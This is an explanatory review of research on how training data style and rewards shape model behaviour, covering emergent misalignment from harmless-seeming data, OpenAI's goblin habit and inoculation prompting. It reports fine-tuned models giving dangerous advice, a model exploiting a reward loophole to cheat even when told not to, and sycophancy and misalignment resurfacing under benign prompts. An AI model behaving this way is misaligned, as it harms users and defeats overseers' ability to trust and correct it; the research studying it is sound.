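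Better test design solves only part of the problem. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a test with two judges from different model families and separate scoring instructions for eight behaviours, including deception and sycophancy. For most datasets, they also trained a comparison model on the same prompts with good answers. These precautions would not remove a bias against swearing if both judges shared it and the comparison model answered politely.

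Their results do support Hunter's decision to look beyond a single score. They compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the eight standard questions. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, on a scale from 0 (no change from the original model) to 1 (the worst possible result). A swearing model and an insecure-code model could therefore have the same misalignment rate but behave quite differently.

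### Whether swearing has a direction of its own

Hunter later looked for this difference inside the models. *Geometric Structure of Emergent Misalignment* compares six fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Hunter had trained two of them, one on profanity and one on malicious code. Other researchers had trained the rest on bad financial advice, dangerous sports advice and, in two cases, bad medical advice. For each model, he computed a direction from the difference between its average activations for harmful and for neutral prompts. He then compared pairs of directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

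| Pair of models | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Medical advice and its replication | 0.853 |
| Financial and sports advice | 0.746 |
| Profanity and malicious code | 0.412 |
| Profanity and medical advice | −0.235 |

The average direction of the profanity and malicious-code models was 100.2° from that of the two medical models, and each group's directions shared less than 6% of their variance with the other's. Hunter concludes that emergent misalignment has several independent causes, one of which is an aggressive persona that a style can bring out.

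The evidence for this is weak. Hunter calls the text a late draft, and its introduction still refers to a dominant shared component, which contradicts the conclusion. A commenter on *There are at least 2 emergent misalignment directions*, where Hunter first announced the finding, objected that training runs can differ considerably when only the random seed changes. Hunter replied that the close match between the two medical models makes chance an unlikely explanation. That match is good evidence about medical advice, but nobody has replicated the profanity model. The profanity model also resembles the malicious-code model only moderately, and some of that resemblance may come from Hunter's training procedure, since he trained both.

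Soligo (2025) reported the opposite in a seminar talk, where he said that different misaligned models learn the same direction. His examples include models trained on insecure code and on bad medical advice, but Hunter's malicious-code and medical directions were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of −0.081. Their results therefore disagree about more than swearing. Differences in the models or in how the two researchers calculated the directions could explain this.

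Hunter also added each direction to the activations of other models. His two directions made the other researchers' models more misaligned, with 57% to 64% of the effect they had in the models they came from. The other researchers' directions had only 12% to 15% of their original effect when added to his models. He suggests that a change of persona may affect safety more broadly than bad advice does. But he measured misalignment with his earlier automatic method, so if the profanity direction simply made the other models swear, the judge may have given them worse scores for that.

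### Unpopular tastes

The other two experiments are often grouped with Hunter's because their training answers were also harmless. They changed different things, however.

| Experiment | Trained model | What changed in the training answers | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter | Llama 3.1 8B | The wording | 10 of the 75 rated worst |
| Woodruff | GPT-4.1 | The preference expressed | 15.9% on average |
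| Bostock | GPT-4.1 nano | The choice of answer, and often its tone | Rare |

In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff (2025) reports that misaligned models tend to express preferences for art, music and architecture that most people dislike. To test whether training on such preferences could cause misalignment, Woodruff selected some of them, had Claude Sonnet 4 produce more, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the full set. In each example, a user asked an open question about taste and the assistant named something unpopular. The trained model gave misaligned answers to an average of 15.9% of the questions from the insecure-code study.

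The main control used popular preferences, expressed in the same contexts and just as forcefully, and it led to notably less misalignment. Woodruff also tried longer answers that explained the preference, in both strong and mild versions, and the unpopular ones still caused misalignment. Results with Qwen2.5 32B were similar. The controls are good evidence that unpopularity matters, but a preference is part of an answer's content, not its style. The experiment changed the opinion and kept the style roughly constant, while Hunter tried to do the reverse.

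One commenter pointed out that many evil opinions are also unpopular, so the model might have learned only to say unpopular things. To tell these apart, the commenter suggested asking about popular advice that may be bad, such as telling people to follow their passion when they choose a career. Another commenter replied that dangerous practical advice also scores badly on the standard questions, and that such advice would be harmful whether or not it was popular.

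Other suggestions concerned the character behind the answers. Someone who admits to an unfashionable taste with embarrassment is probably being honest, but someone who smirks about it may want to provoke. Woodruff's milder answers partly test this, but they don't sound embarrassed. Another useful check would be to train on prompts that explicitly ask for an unpopular taste, since asking for insecure code removed the effect in the original study.

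### Toilet humour

*Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* (Bostock, 2025) used an even less serious dataset of 200 short answers, written by Claude, that were correct but scatological. For example, one answer named dog mess as something that might be on a pavement. A separate copy of Claude found nothing harmful in the answers. Bostock trained GPT-4.1 nano on them and asked it each of the eight standard questions 200 times. Harmful answers were rare but more common than before training. The model sometimes told users to mix household cleaning products, which can release poisonous gas, or wished for instructions on hacking into a government database.

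The experiment changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. The answers were correct, but dog mess is a different answer from leaves or litter. The project was also partly humorous, and Bostock finished it in an afternoon. In the comments, Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the insecure-code study, pointed out that fine-tuning on harmless data can by itself produce 1% to 2% misaligned answers on these questions. Bostock then added, for comparison, a model trained on normal answers to the same questions, and it gave fewer harmful answers than the scatological one.

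Another commenter objected that the average harm score had hardly risen. A few harmful answers would barely move the average. The judge gave most answers a score of 5, so if 1% of them scored 90 instead, the average would rise only to 5.85. The small increase does not rule out a real effect, but it does mean the evidence depends on a handful of answers.

Bostock noticed a weakness in the control. Training on the scatological answers started with a loss of about 6, compared with about 3 for the normal ones, and both fell to about 1. The scatological data therefore changed the model more, and a larger change might do more damage whatever the subject. *Will Non-Dual Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* (2025) offers some evidence against this. It rewrites the scatological answers in the language of non-dualism, the contemplative idea that the self and the world are not separate. Training started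 with an even higher loss, about 7, but the model gave fewer harmful answers. As a commenter objected, the rewritten answers were no longer helpful, and the model may mainly have learned to talk like a mystic. For example, if a model is offered a wish and explains that wishes come from a sense of lack, it has little opportunity to ask for anything harmful.

One commenter on Bostock's post proposed an explanation that could cover all three experiments. A model is trained on so much text by AI assistants that it has learned they don't normally talk about excrement or, one might add, swear. Training on such answers is strong evidence that the speaker is not a normal assistant, so the model may instead imitate another familiar character, the assistant that users have tricked into misbehaving. On this view, a style could cause harm even if the people who use it are no worse than anyone else. But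 normal assistants rarely answer in African American Vernacular English either, and Hunter counts his model trained on it as aligned. If that result holds up, the effect depends on the style's associations as well as on how unusual it is for an assistant.

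## Goblins in ChatGPT: a rewarded style that spread

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the training data and then looked for side effects. OpenAI had to work backwards from a side effect when ChatGPT began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) traces the habit to reinforcement learning for one optional personality. The habit then spread to the rest of ChatGPT and to a later model that never had the personality. The report is short and gives few numbers, but enough for some checks. Researchers have since reproduced part of the effect in small models.

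### From a complaint to a personality

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began to look for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI was not especially alarmed. A word can still be very rare after a rise of this size. If it had appeared once per 100,000 answers, a 175% increase would bring it to fewer than three. The report gives no absolute rates, so readers can't tell how often an ordinary user saw the word "goblin".

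The increase was larger with GPT-5.4. In the Hacker News discussion *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, one user complained of seeing the words about once an hour. Another pointed out that some programmers have long used "gremlins" as a joking name for messy problems, so the model might be overusing a habit from one part of its training data.

OpenAI then compared the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose from. The system prompt for the one called "Nerdy" described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and asked for playful language to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of responses gives

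Nerdy: 66.7 ÷ 2.5 ≈ 26.7

everything else: 33.3 ÷ 97.5 ≈ 0.34

so mentions per response were about 78 times as frequent with Nerdy as without it.

OpenAI argues that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. In *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, the blogger andreea calls this argument reasonable but insufficient, because internet culture provides the vocabulary. A fashionable word could well appear mostly where the prompt asks for playfulness. People who choose a nerdy personality may also talk more about fantasy games. The 78-fold difference helped OpenAI decide where to look, but it doesn't show that training caused the habit.

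### What the reward favoured

The training records are better evidence. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward OpenAI had used to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give the answers with creatures higher scores. A difference in what users talk about can't explain this, because the tasks were the same. Chance is also unlikely to explain it. A figure of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets. If there were 21, then 16 favoured creatures, and 21 coin tosses produce 16 or more heads only about 1.3% of the time. OpenAI does not report the number of datasets or how much higher the scores were.

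The audit also doesn't show whether the word itself earned the extra reward. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, so a reward for playfulness would favour it even if the word had no effect on the score. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the answer again would settle this.

The model may learn the habit either way. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt x, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score to get that answer's advantage, A. It then changes the weights in the direction

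A × gradient of [log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + …]

where y₁, y₂ and so on are the answer's tokens. Every token has the same multiplier, so "goblin" becomes more probable along with whatever else was in a high-scoring answer. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), on a model from another developer, describes a more extreme case. Short bursts of random tokens sometimes interrupted the model's reasoning, and the developers found that these bursts probably reinforced themselves because some successful, rewarded answers contained them. They give no measurement of this effect, but nobody would suspect a reward of favouring gibberish for its own sake.

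Small preferences can also build up. If each round of training raised a word's frequency by 10%, the word would be about 41 times as frequent after 39 rounds.

### How the habit left the personality

OpenAI applied the reward only to answers written with the Nerdy prompt. But it found that creature words increased during training by nearly the same proportion in samples without that prompt as in samples with it. This is compatible with the 78-fold difference, because equal proportional growth leaves a ratio unchanged. Suppose, with made-up rates, that a model mentions goblins 78 times per 100,000 responses with the Nerdy prompt and once per 100,000 without it. If both rates triple, to 234 and 3, the ratio is still 78 and Nerdy's share of all mentions is still two thirds.

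A simplified equation suggests why the growth might be proportional. Suppose the log-odds of a goblin depend on two added terms:

log-odds = (term for this prompt) + (term shared by all prompts)

If training raises the shared term by δ, it multiplies the odds by e^δ under every prompt. If it raises only the Nerdy term, the odds under other prompts stay the same. Like the bakery's answers about bread, the reward was consistent with both solutions, since it scored only Nerdy answers. We would expect equal proportional growth across prompts if training had mainly changed the shared term.

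Figures from actual use look different. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* reports how goblin mentions changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's chart.

| Personality | Change in mentions | New level as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient and Professional | Fell | Below 1 |

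The ratio of Nerdy's mention rate to the default personality's grew about 24-fold, so these increases were far from equal. In the equation's terms, the default's log-odds rose only about 13% as much as Nerdy's, as long as mentions are rare. The habit spread most to Quirky and Friendly, whose names suggest they are most like Nerdy.

OpenAI does not explain the discrepancy or identify the training run behind its comparison. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 probably differ in much more than the Nerdy reward, and the requests used to produce the samples from training may have differed from those of real users. Both sets of figures show creature words becoming more common outside Nerdy, but they give different estimates of how much of the increase carried over.

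### Training small models to mention goblins

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, ran a controlled version of the case. They had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer varied requests as a nerdy, playful mentor who always mentions a goblin. When a user asked for the time in Perth, for example, the answer included "ancient wisdom of the goblins". They then fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on these answers. They trained each copy with a different system prompt, which left out the instruction about goblins.

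How far the habit spread depended heavily on the training prompt. When that prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the Qwen model later mentioned goblins in 56.0% of its answers with the same prompt and 39.4% with other prompts, a difference of 16.6 percentage points. With the nerdy-mentor prompt, the difference was 61.9 points, so the habit appeared mostly with the prompt used in training.

The two teams measured spread differently, which may explain why this result seems to contradict OpenAI's. In a related experiment with three of the training prompts, goblins appeared in an average of 63.8% of answers with the training prompt and 0.4% with other prompts. If the untrained model had mentioned goblins in 0.01% of its answers, 0.4% would be a 40-fold rise. OpenAI's proportional comparison makes such a rise prominent, but it is easy to miss in a comparison of percentage points, where it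 is only 0.39.

Earlier training also affects how far the habit spreads. Zhao and colleagues first trained a model on goblin answers with no system prompt, and it then mentioned goblins in 46.4% of its answers under other prompts. When they trained it again with one of the three prompts, the rate under the others rose to 68.0%. In a model without the first stage, the same training had hardly changed the rate under other prompts. Commercial models go through many stages of training, so a habit that already appears in the default setting may become more common there even when a developer rewards it only under a special prompt.

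The researchers attribute the spread to a default persona that influences a model's answers under every prompt. They argue that training under a prompt that brings out something close to this persona changes the persona itself, which affects answers under other prompts too. To test this, they averaged the model's activations for each prompt and measured how far each average was from the one without a system prompt. Behaviours tended to spread less when this distance was greater before training, with an average correlation across four trained behaviours of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. The researchers also restored the original model's activations at selected tokens. When the goblin habit had stayed with one prompt, restoring the activations at the system prompt reduced it. When the habit had spread from the helpful-assistant prompt, restoring them at the tokens that open every assistant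 answer had more effect.

All these goblin models learned by supervised fine-tuning, whereas OpenAI's rewards worked through reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning in an experiment on cheating in programming problems. They trained Qwen3-4B with a prompt that described an expert programmer, and a loophole let it earn full reward without solving the problem. After training, it cheated in 49.8% of its answers with that prompt and in 42% to 55% with three others, one of which forbade cheating. So a rewarded behaviour can spread to other prompts without anyone reusing the model's answers as training data. However, the experiment tested cheating rather than a style, and its training prompt was an ordinary one for programming problems.

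### The loop through reused answers

OpenAI believes that reusing model answers also contributed to the spread. The Nerdy reward favoured playful answers, some of which contained creature words, so the model used such words more often. OpenAI then used answers written by its models as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which reinforced the habit. When it searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics, but that most mentions of frogs were justified.

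OpenAI says GPT-5.5 kept the habit because its training had begun before the company found the cause. The model never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that when OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn out of text characters, the drawing looked more like a goblin.

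Reuse alone would normally copy a habit at about its existing rate, as it did with the stock opening in the news summaries that Karouzos and colleagues studied. For the habit to grow, something must favour the answers that contain it. Suppose 1% of a model's answers mention goblins and a developer's filter is twice as likely to keep those answers as any others. If p is the share before filtering, the share in the new training data is

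2p ÷ (1 + p)

which is about 2% after one round. If each new model reproduces the share in its data, it reaches 3.9% after a second round and 7.5% after a third.

Alternatively, OpenAI may have stored answers written with the Nerdy prompt but left the prompt out of the training examples. A model trained on them would learn to write in the Nerdy style by default. The report doesn't describe how OpenAI selected the answers or whether it kept their prompts, so both mechanisms are guesses. The report also doesn't separate the effect of reusing answers from the effect of reinforcement learning. OpenAI could do so by training one copy of a model with the Nerdy reward, another on the reused answers and a third with neither, then counting creature words in each model's answers.

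### What people outside OpenAI could see

Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, independently plotted creature words in the answers of successive GPT models and said the plot confirmed the habit. Arena's version of GPT-5.5 had no instruction against mentioning creatures, according to a post quoted in *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*. Arena's plot makes it unlikely that OpenAI merely misread its own data, though it can't confirm the cause.

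*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes about an hour of mostly failed attempts to draw out the habit with short questions. Asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 chose "giraffe" every time, while GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" five times. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 all answered an open question about fantasy and adventure without mentioning goblins. The piece takes this as evidence that training on human feedback was not responsible, and leans towards explaining the habit as a state that coding prompts sometimes bring out.

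OpenAI's report soon pointed back to training rewards. The test failed because one-word answers leave no room for the creature metaphors that made up the habit, and because ten answers are too few to detect something rare. If 1% of answers mentioned a goblin, a sample of ten would contain none about 90% of the time. A commenter who had asked GPT-5.5 for a wry sense of humour, and then told it he liked the goblins, reported seeing them in every other reply.

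Before the report appeared, the blogger Scott Alexander guessed that a few human raters enjoyed goblin imagery and that training had exaggerated their approval. His guess was close, but OpenAI attributes the habit to the reward for the Nerdy style and doesn't say whether raters' tastes shaped that reward. OpenAI therefore gives a fuller explanation of how the habit grew than of why the reward favoured goblins.

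### Removing the goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, after the launch of GPT-5.4, and creature words in GPT-5.4 Thinking became less common. Retiring the personality would have reduced them even if the model itself had not changed. If former Nerdy users' answers had then mentioned goblins as rarely as everyone else's, total mentions would have fallen by about 66%. The drop is therefore weak evidence about whether the default personality still had the habit of using these words.

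For later models, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out training data that contained creature words. These measures address both suspected causes, but the report includes no results from a model trained after them. A word filter works only for habits that someone has noticed. The goblin habit is easy to measure by counting words because "goblin" seldom belongs in an answer about tax or software. A word filter would not catch a habit of flattering the user or ending every paragraph with a moral, though either could spread in the same way.

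It was too late to do this for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to the model's system prompt in Codex. Willison (2026) published the text the day before OpenAI's report: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures", unless they are unmistakably relevant to the user's request. The instruction appears twice in a prompt of more than 3,500 words, according to an Ars Technica article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'*. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction.

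The instruction does not change GPT-5.5's weights, so PC Gamer was right to call it a band-aid that leaves the root cause in place in that model, but the criticism overlooks the changes to the training of later models. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to accept every harmful request, then added a system prompt that told it to refuse them. Acceptance fell from 100% to 26.2%, compared with 0% for the model before this training. This suggests that an instruction can suppress much of a trained habit but not all of it.

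The same researchers propose a way to keep a style within its prompt from the start. While training a model with one system prompt, they add a penalty for any change in its answers without a system prompt:

loss = task loss + KL(original model ‖ new model)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model's token probabilities have moved from the original's. The penalty on it applies only to answers without a system prompt. For the Qwen model trained on goblins with a helpful-assistant prompt, the penalty cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56.0% to 61.0%. Mixing in the original model's own answers worked about as well.

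A similar approach might have let OpenAI keep a playful Nerdy personality and protect the default one. But in the programming experiment, a reinforcement learning version of the penalty almost eliminated cheating under the training prompt too. Nobody wanted the cheating, but if the penalty affected a rewarded style in the same way, it could remove some of the playfulness that OpenAI had set out to teach.

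## Naming an unwanted style in the training prompt

The effects of OpenAI's Nerdy reward spread to other personalities, although OpenAI had applied the reward under only one prompt. But a training prompt can sometimes stop a style from spreading if it explicitly asks for that style. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The trainer identifies an unwanted trait in the training answers, adds a sentence requesting it to every training prompt, fine-tunes the model on the unchanged answers, and removes the sentence before anyone uses the model. For example, if a company's sample answers are accurate but sarcastic, the sentence might be "You are always sarcastic." The model should then learn the facts without becoming sarcastic.

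### Spanish and capitals

In the simplest experiment, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school maths problems. The questions were in English, but GPT-4o had translated the worked solutions into Spanish and put them into capitals, so one began "NATALIA VENDIÓ". During training, the system prompt said that the model always speaks Spanish. When the researchers removed that prompt and asked general questions, the model answered in English but still wrote in capitals.

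They also trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, naming each trait in turn. The table gives the percentage of its answers that showed only one of the two traits. The two test prompts were "You are a helpful assistant" and the same prompt with "Be concise" added.

| Trait named in training | English capitals, helpful | Ordinary Spanish, helpful | English capitals, concise | Ordinary Spanish, concise |
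|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Spanish | 35 | 4 | 75 | 0 |
| Capitals | 0 | 100 | 0 | 96 |

The first row is close to zero because the model had learned both habits and used them together. Naming the capitals worked almost perfectly. Naming Spanish worked less well, with only 35% of answers in English capitals under the helpful-assistant prompt. The table doesn't show whether the rest were in plain English or capitalised Spanish. Plain English seems more likely, because Tan and colleagues report that naming Spanish also affected how well models learned the capitals, for reasons they could not explain.

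The method also works when the two traits appear in different answers. The researchers trained Qwen on a dataset with half the answers in German and half in Spanish, and for one of the languages, they named it in the prompts for its answers. Within 50 training steps, the model gave high probability to answers in the other language.

### Less surprise, less change

Tan and colleagues suggest that the added sentence works by making the trait less surprising to the model. Suppose the model reads an English question, but the training answer is in Spanish, and the model gives the next Spanish token a probability of 0.05. That token adds −log 0.05, or about 3.0, to the loss. If the prompt states that the model always speaks Spanish, the probability might already be 0.9, and the token would add only about 0.1.

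The pressure to change the model falls as well. The network computes a score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct token has probability p, the slope of the loss with respect to its score is

slope = p − 1

which is −0.95 in the first case and −0.10 in the second. Training therefore pushes the Spanish token's score up about nine times less hard when the sentence is present. The capitals are still unexpected, so the pressure to learn them remains.

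The best evidence for this explanation comes from an experiment with two invented characters. The team first trained Qwen to answer in German when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers with the Alice prompt, and it still answered in Spanish as Bob. German spread to Bob's answers when they used a helpful-assistant prompt in the second stage instead, or when they kept the Alice prompt but skipped the first stage. So the Alice prompt kept German out of Bob's answers only if the model had already learned to associate Alice with German. A similar experiment in which Alice wrote in capitals and Bob spoke Spanish gave a less consistent result, because naming Alice had only a weak effect.

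In another experiment by Tan and colleagues, training a model on number sequences written by an owl-loving model raised the rate at which it named the owl as its favourite animal from about 10% to 25%. Training prompts about loving owls and about hating owls both prevented this increase, but one about loving birds did not. The effect of the prompt about hating owls is harder to explain, because hating owls shouldn't make a love of owls more likely. The researchers suspect that the model had mainly learned to give the word "owl" more prominence, which either prompt about owls would also do.

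### Predicting which sentence will work

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the method independently, and their paper has the same main title. They express the idea as a formula, which with simpler symbols is

T_after = T_before + k × (T_data − T_prompted)

T_before and T_after measure how strongly the model shows a trait under a normal prompt, before and after training. T_data is the trait's strength in the training answers, and T_prompted is its strength when the untrained model receives the added sentence. The factor k is the share of the change that remains when the sentence is removed from the prompt.

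Suppose that k is 1, a model scores 40 for brevity, and the training answers score 80 (these scores are made up). Ordinary training would raise the model's score to 80. If a request for brevity in the training prompt already raises it to 75, training adds only the remaining 5 points, so the model scores 45 under a normal prompt. A request that brings out more of the trait than the training answers contain should push the final score below 40, and Wichers and colleagues saw one such case.

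The researchers tested the formula on GPT-4.1 mini with answers that were both playful and brief. When the training prompts asked for brief answers, the model learned almost as much playfulness as it did without the request, and almost none of the brevity. Playfulness and empathy were harder to separate. Asking for playfulness stopped the model from learning to be playful, but also from learning empathy, which the researchers wanted to keep. They suggest that playful answers tend to be empathetic anyway, so the request made both traits less surprising. Across 32 combinations of trait and training, k was usually close to 1. However, GPT-4.1 mini was not only the model under test but also wrote the training answers and rated the results, so a different judge would make this evidence stronger.

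The formula also suggests a way to choose a sentence with little compute, which is to try several on the untrained model and keep the one that brings out the unwanted trait most strongly. In four of five cases, the correlation between how strongly a sentence brought out the trait and how well it worked after training was between 0.57 and 0.90. The fifth case used a base model that didn't follow the instructions, so the measure was useless.

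Small changes in the wording of a training prompt can greatly change its effect. Wichers and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on maths answers that praised users and agreed with them, where the users were always right. The model learned to agree with wrong answers too. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts reduced this sycophancy, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the sentence much less effective. Training prompts that requested praise made the model praise users less, but generally left it just as willing to accept wrong answers, or more so. Naming a friendly manner in the prompt may therefore reduce that manner without reducing the agreement learned alongside it.

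A prompt also can't help much if it can't bring out the trait. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) tested traits of this kind and found that its prompts elicited them only weakly. An author's voice might be similarly hard to name, since simply requesting one worked poorly on Llama 2. The trainer also has to know about the trait before training. The Nerdy prompt called for playful language but not for goblins, so on this account the goblins would still have been surprising. However, that case involved reinforcement learning, while both teams tested only supervised fine-tuning.

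### Would any distinctive sentence do?

A sentence that appears in every training prompt could also work simply as a label. The model might learn to show the traits of the training answers only when the label is present. An unrelated sentence, such as a fact about honey, would then prevent unwanted Spanish in answers to unlabelled prompts as well as a request for Spanish would, but those answers would lose the wanted traits too.

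In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) looked for this effect in seven experiments based on the two original papers and found it in some of them. When they trained a model on French, playful answers, or on poetic, sceptical ones, irrelevant sentences partly or fully suppressed some of the traits. A fixed request for the unwanted trait also suppressed the wanted one.

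In the Spanish and capitals experiment, by contrast, irrelevant sentences suppressed neither habit, and both appeared more strongly on general questions than after training with an ordinary prompt. This counts against the label explanation for that experiment. But asking for one habit weakened both, whereas the Qwen model in the original experiment still used Spanish in at least 96% of its answers when the prompt named the capitals. The reason for this difference is unclear, though chance could be part of it, since Riché and Warncke ran each condition only once.

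Riché and Warncke also replaced the fixed sentence with thousands of paraphrases, which makes it harder for a model to rely on exact wording. When the training answers were in French and in capitals, this restored the French while the capitals stayed suppressed. In most of the other experiments, the unwanted trait partly returned too. Some of the original suppression may therefore have come from the fixed wording, although Riché and Warncke note that paraphrasing might also interfere with the intended mechanism.

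They conclude that both mechanisms contribute, in proportions that vary by experiment, and that when the method works well, it usually affects the requested trait most. Wichers and colleagues likewise found that unrelated instructions, such as "Answer in English", worked much worse than relevant ones. Anyone testing the method should still train a second model with an irrelevant sentence, because comparing only against a model trained with no added sentence can't separate the two effects.

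Riché and Warncke point out that a prompt can also seem to succeed because it leaves the model almost nothing to learn. This happens when the prompt requests everything the data teaches. For example, a training prompt asking for Spanish in capitals would probably prevent both habits, but leaving the model untrained would also prevent them.

### When the style comes back

A model may stop using the unwanted style in ordinary answers but still use it under other prompts. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*. They trained two Qwen models on capitalised maths answers in French, German, Italian or Spanish, with the sentence "You always capitalize your responses." in the training prompt. They then tested the models with 20 system prompts, including requests to write like a royal herald, a town crier or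 an emergency alert system.

Kwon and colleagues compared the models' activations just before each answer with the average activations during training. The more similar they were, the more capitals the model used, with rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.92 for the two models (1 would be a perfect match in order). Similarity in wording between the prompt and the training sentence had weak negative correlations with the use of capitals (−0.24 and −0.19), probably because "Do not write in uppercase" resembles the training sentence but asks for the opposite. Prompts that mention heralds or emergency alerts may also lead a model without this training to use capitals, so part of the correlation with activations could be ordinary prompt-following.

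Ordinary prompt-following can't explain some of the results with harmful behaviour. Tan and colleagues trained a model on insecure code with a prompt describing the model as malicious and evil. It rarely gave misaligned answers without a system prompt, but gave them more often with the prompt "You write secure code". Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) also found misaligned answers under benign prompts after such training in *Conditional misalignment*.

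This also complicates the earlier finding that a model does not become misaligned if users in its training data ask for insecure code for educational purposes. When Tan and colleagues gave such a model the system prompt "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", it gave misaligned answers a small fraction of the time, while the original model gave none under the same prompt. The educational requests apparently worked like a sentence added to the training prompt, and confined the misalignment to similar settings without fully preventing it.

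Varying the wording of the training prompt doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) put an invented word for a quarantined setting into several differently worded training prompts. Harmful answers were still more common when test prompts mentioned a "quarantine mode" without the invented word.

### Showing the model what to do without the sentence

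If every training prompt asks for the unwanted trait, the model never sees an example of how to answer without that request. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) propose adding such examples. They assume that 5% of the training answers are clean, meaning they show only the wanted trait, and that the rest show both traits. The clean answers get varied prompts that don't ask for the unwanted trait, such as neutral instructions, unrelated statements and requests to avoid it. The other 95% get the usual added sentence asking for it. They also repeat the clean answers until these make up a quarter of the training.

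They tested this in six experiments, two of which involved style. In one, the model was to learn to write in French but not in capital letters, and in the other, to sound confident but not poetic. In all six, when prompts didn't request the unwanted trait, it appeared less often than with the original method. On average, the models also kept more of the wanted trait. Repeating the clean answers does not fully explain the improvement, which was smaller when those answers also had the added sentence.

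The variety of prompts matters, at least for some styles. When all the clean answers had the same helpful-assistant prompt, the poetic style spread more than it did with the original method. The content of the clean answers matters too. In the French experiment, when the clean answers were replaced with ones in neither French nor capitals, the model spoke hardly more French than before training, even though most of the training answers were still in French. The model seems to have learned how to answer ordinary prompts from the few examples without the sentence.

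The unwanted style spread much more when it appeared in the supposedly clean group, while leaving some clean answers in the group that receives the added sentence did little harm. When a trainer is unsure about an answer, the safer choice is therefore to put it in the group that receives the sentence.

Even this version left the model with more of the unwanted trait than training on clean answers alone did. When the unwanted style is capitals, a short program can clean the whole dataset, so naming the style in the prompt has little advantage. The method is more useful for a style such as sarcasm, which is hard to remove from thousands of answers without changing their meaning.

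## How the style of a prompt carries into the answer

A sentence in the training prompts can change which habits a model learns. The wording and layout of a prompt can also affect a model's answers without further training, in three ways. The model may continue in the style of the prompt. It may have learned during training to give a particular kind of answer to prompts in that style. Or the prompt may include an instruction to use a certain style. A prompt writer can use any of these effects on purpose or trigger them by accident.

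### Continuing the text so far

Most documents keep one style throughout. A report that opens with numbered headings usually keeps using them, so a model trained on such reports tends to do the same. In an example from Google's *Prompt design strategies*, a model asked only for an outline of an essay about hummingbirds labelled the points under each heading A, B and C. When the prompt also supplied the heading "I. Introduction" with an asterisk below it, the model wrote the points as bullets.

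Developers could once write the opening words of a model's answer themselves, which gave them a lot of control over its layout. But according to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, an undated guide that covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, Claude models from version 4.6 on return an error if a request ends with a partly written answer. Anthropic now recommends asking for the format directly or using a feature that forces answers into a fixed structure.

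Example answers in a prompt work in much the same way, since the model continues the series with another answer of the same kind. In one of Google's demonstrations, examples changed both a model's choice and how it expressed that choice. The model had to choose the better of two explanations of how snow forms. Without examples, it picked the longer one and gave its reason in a full sentence. The next prompt included two solved examples that favoured short explanations, and an instruction to answer in the same format. The model then picked the shorter explanation and replied only "Answer: Explanation2".

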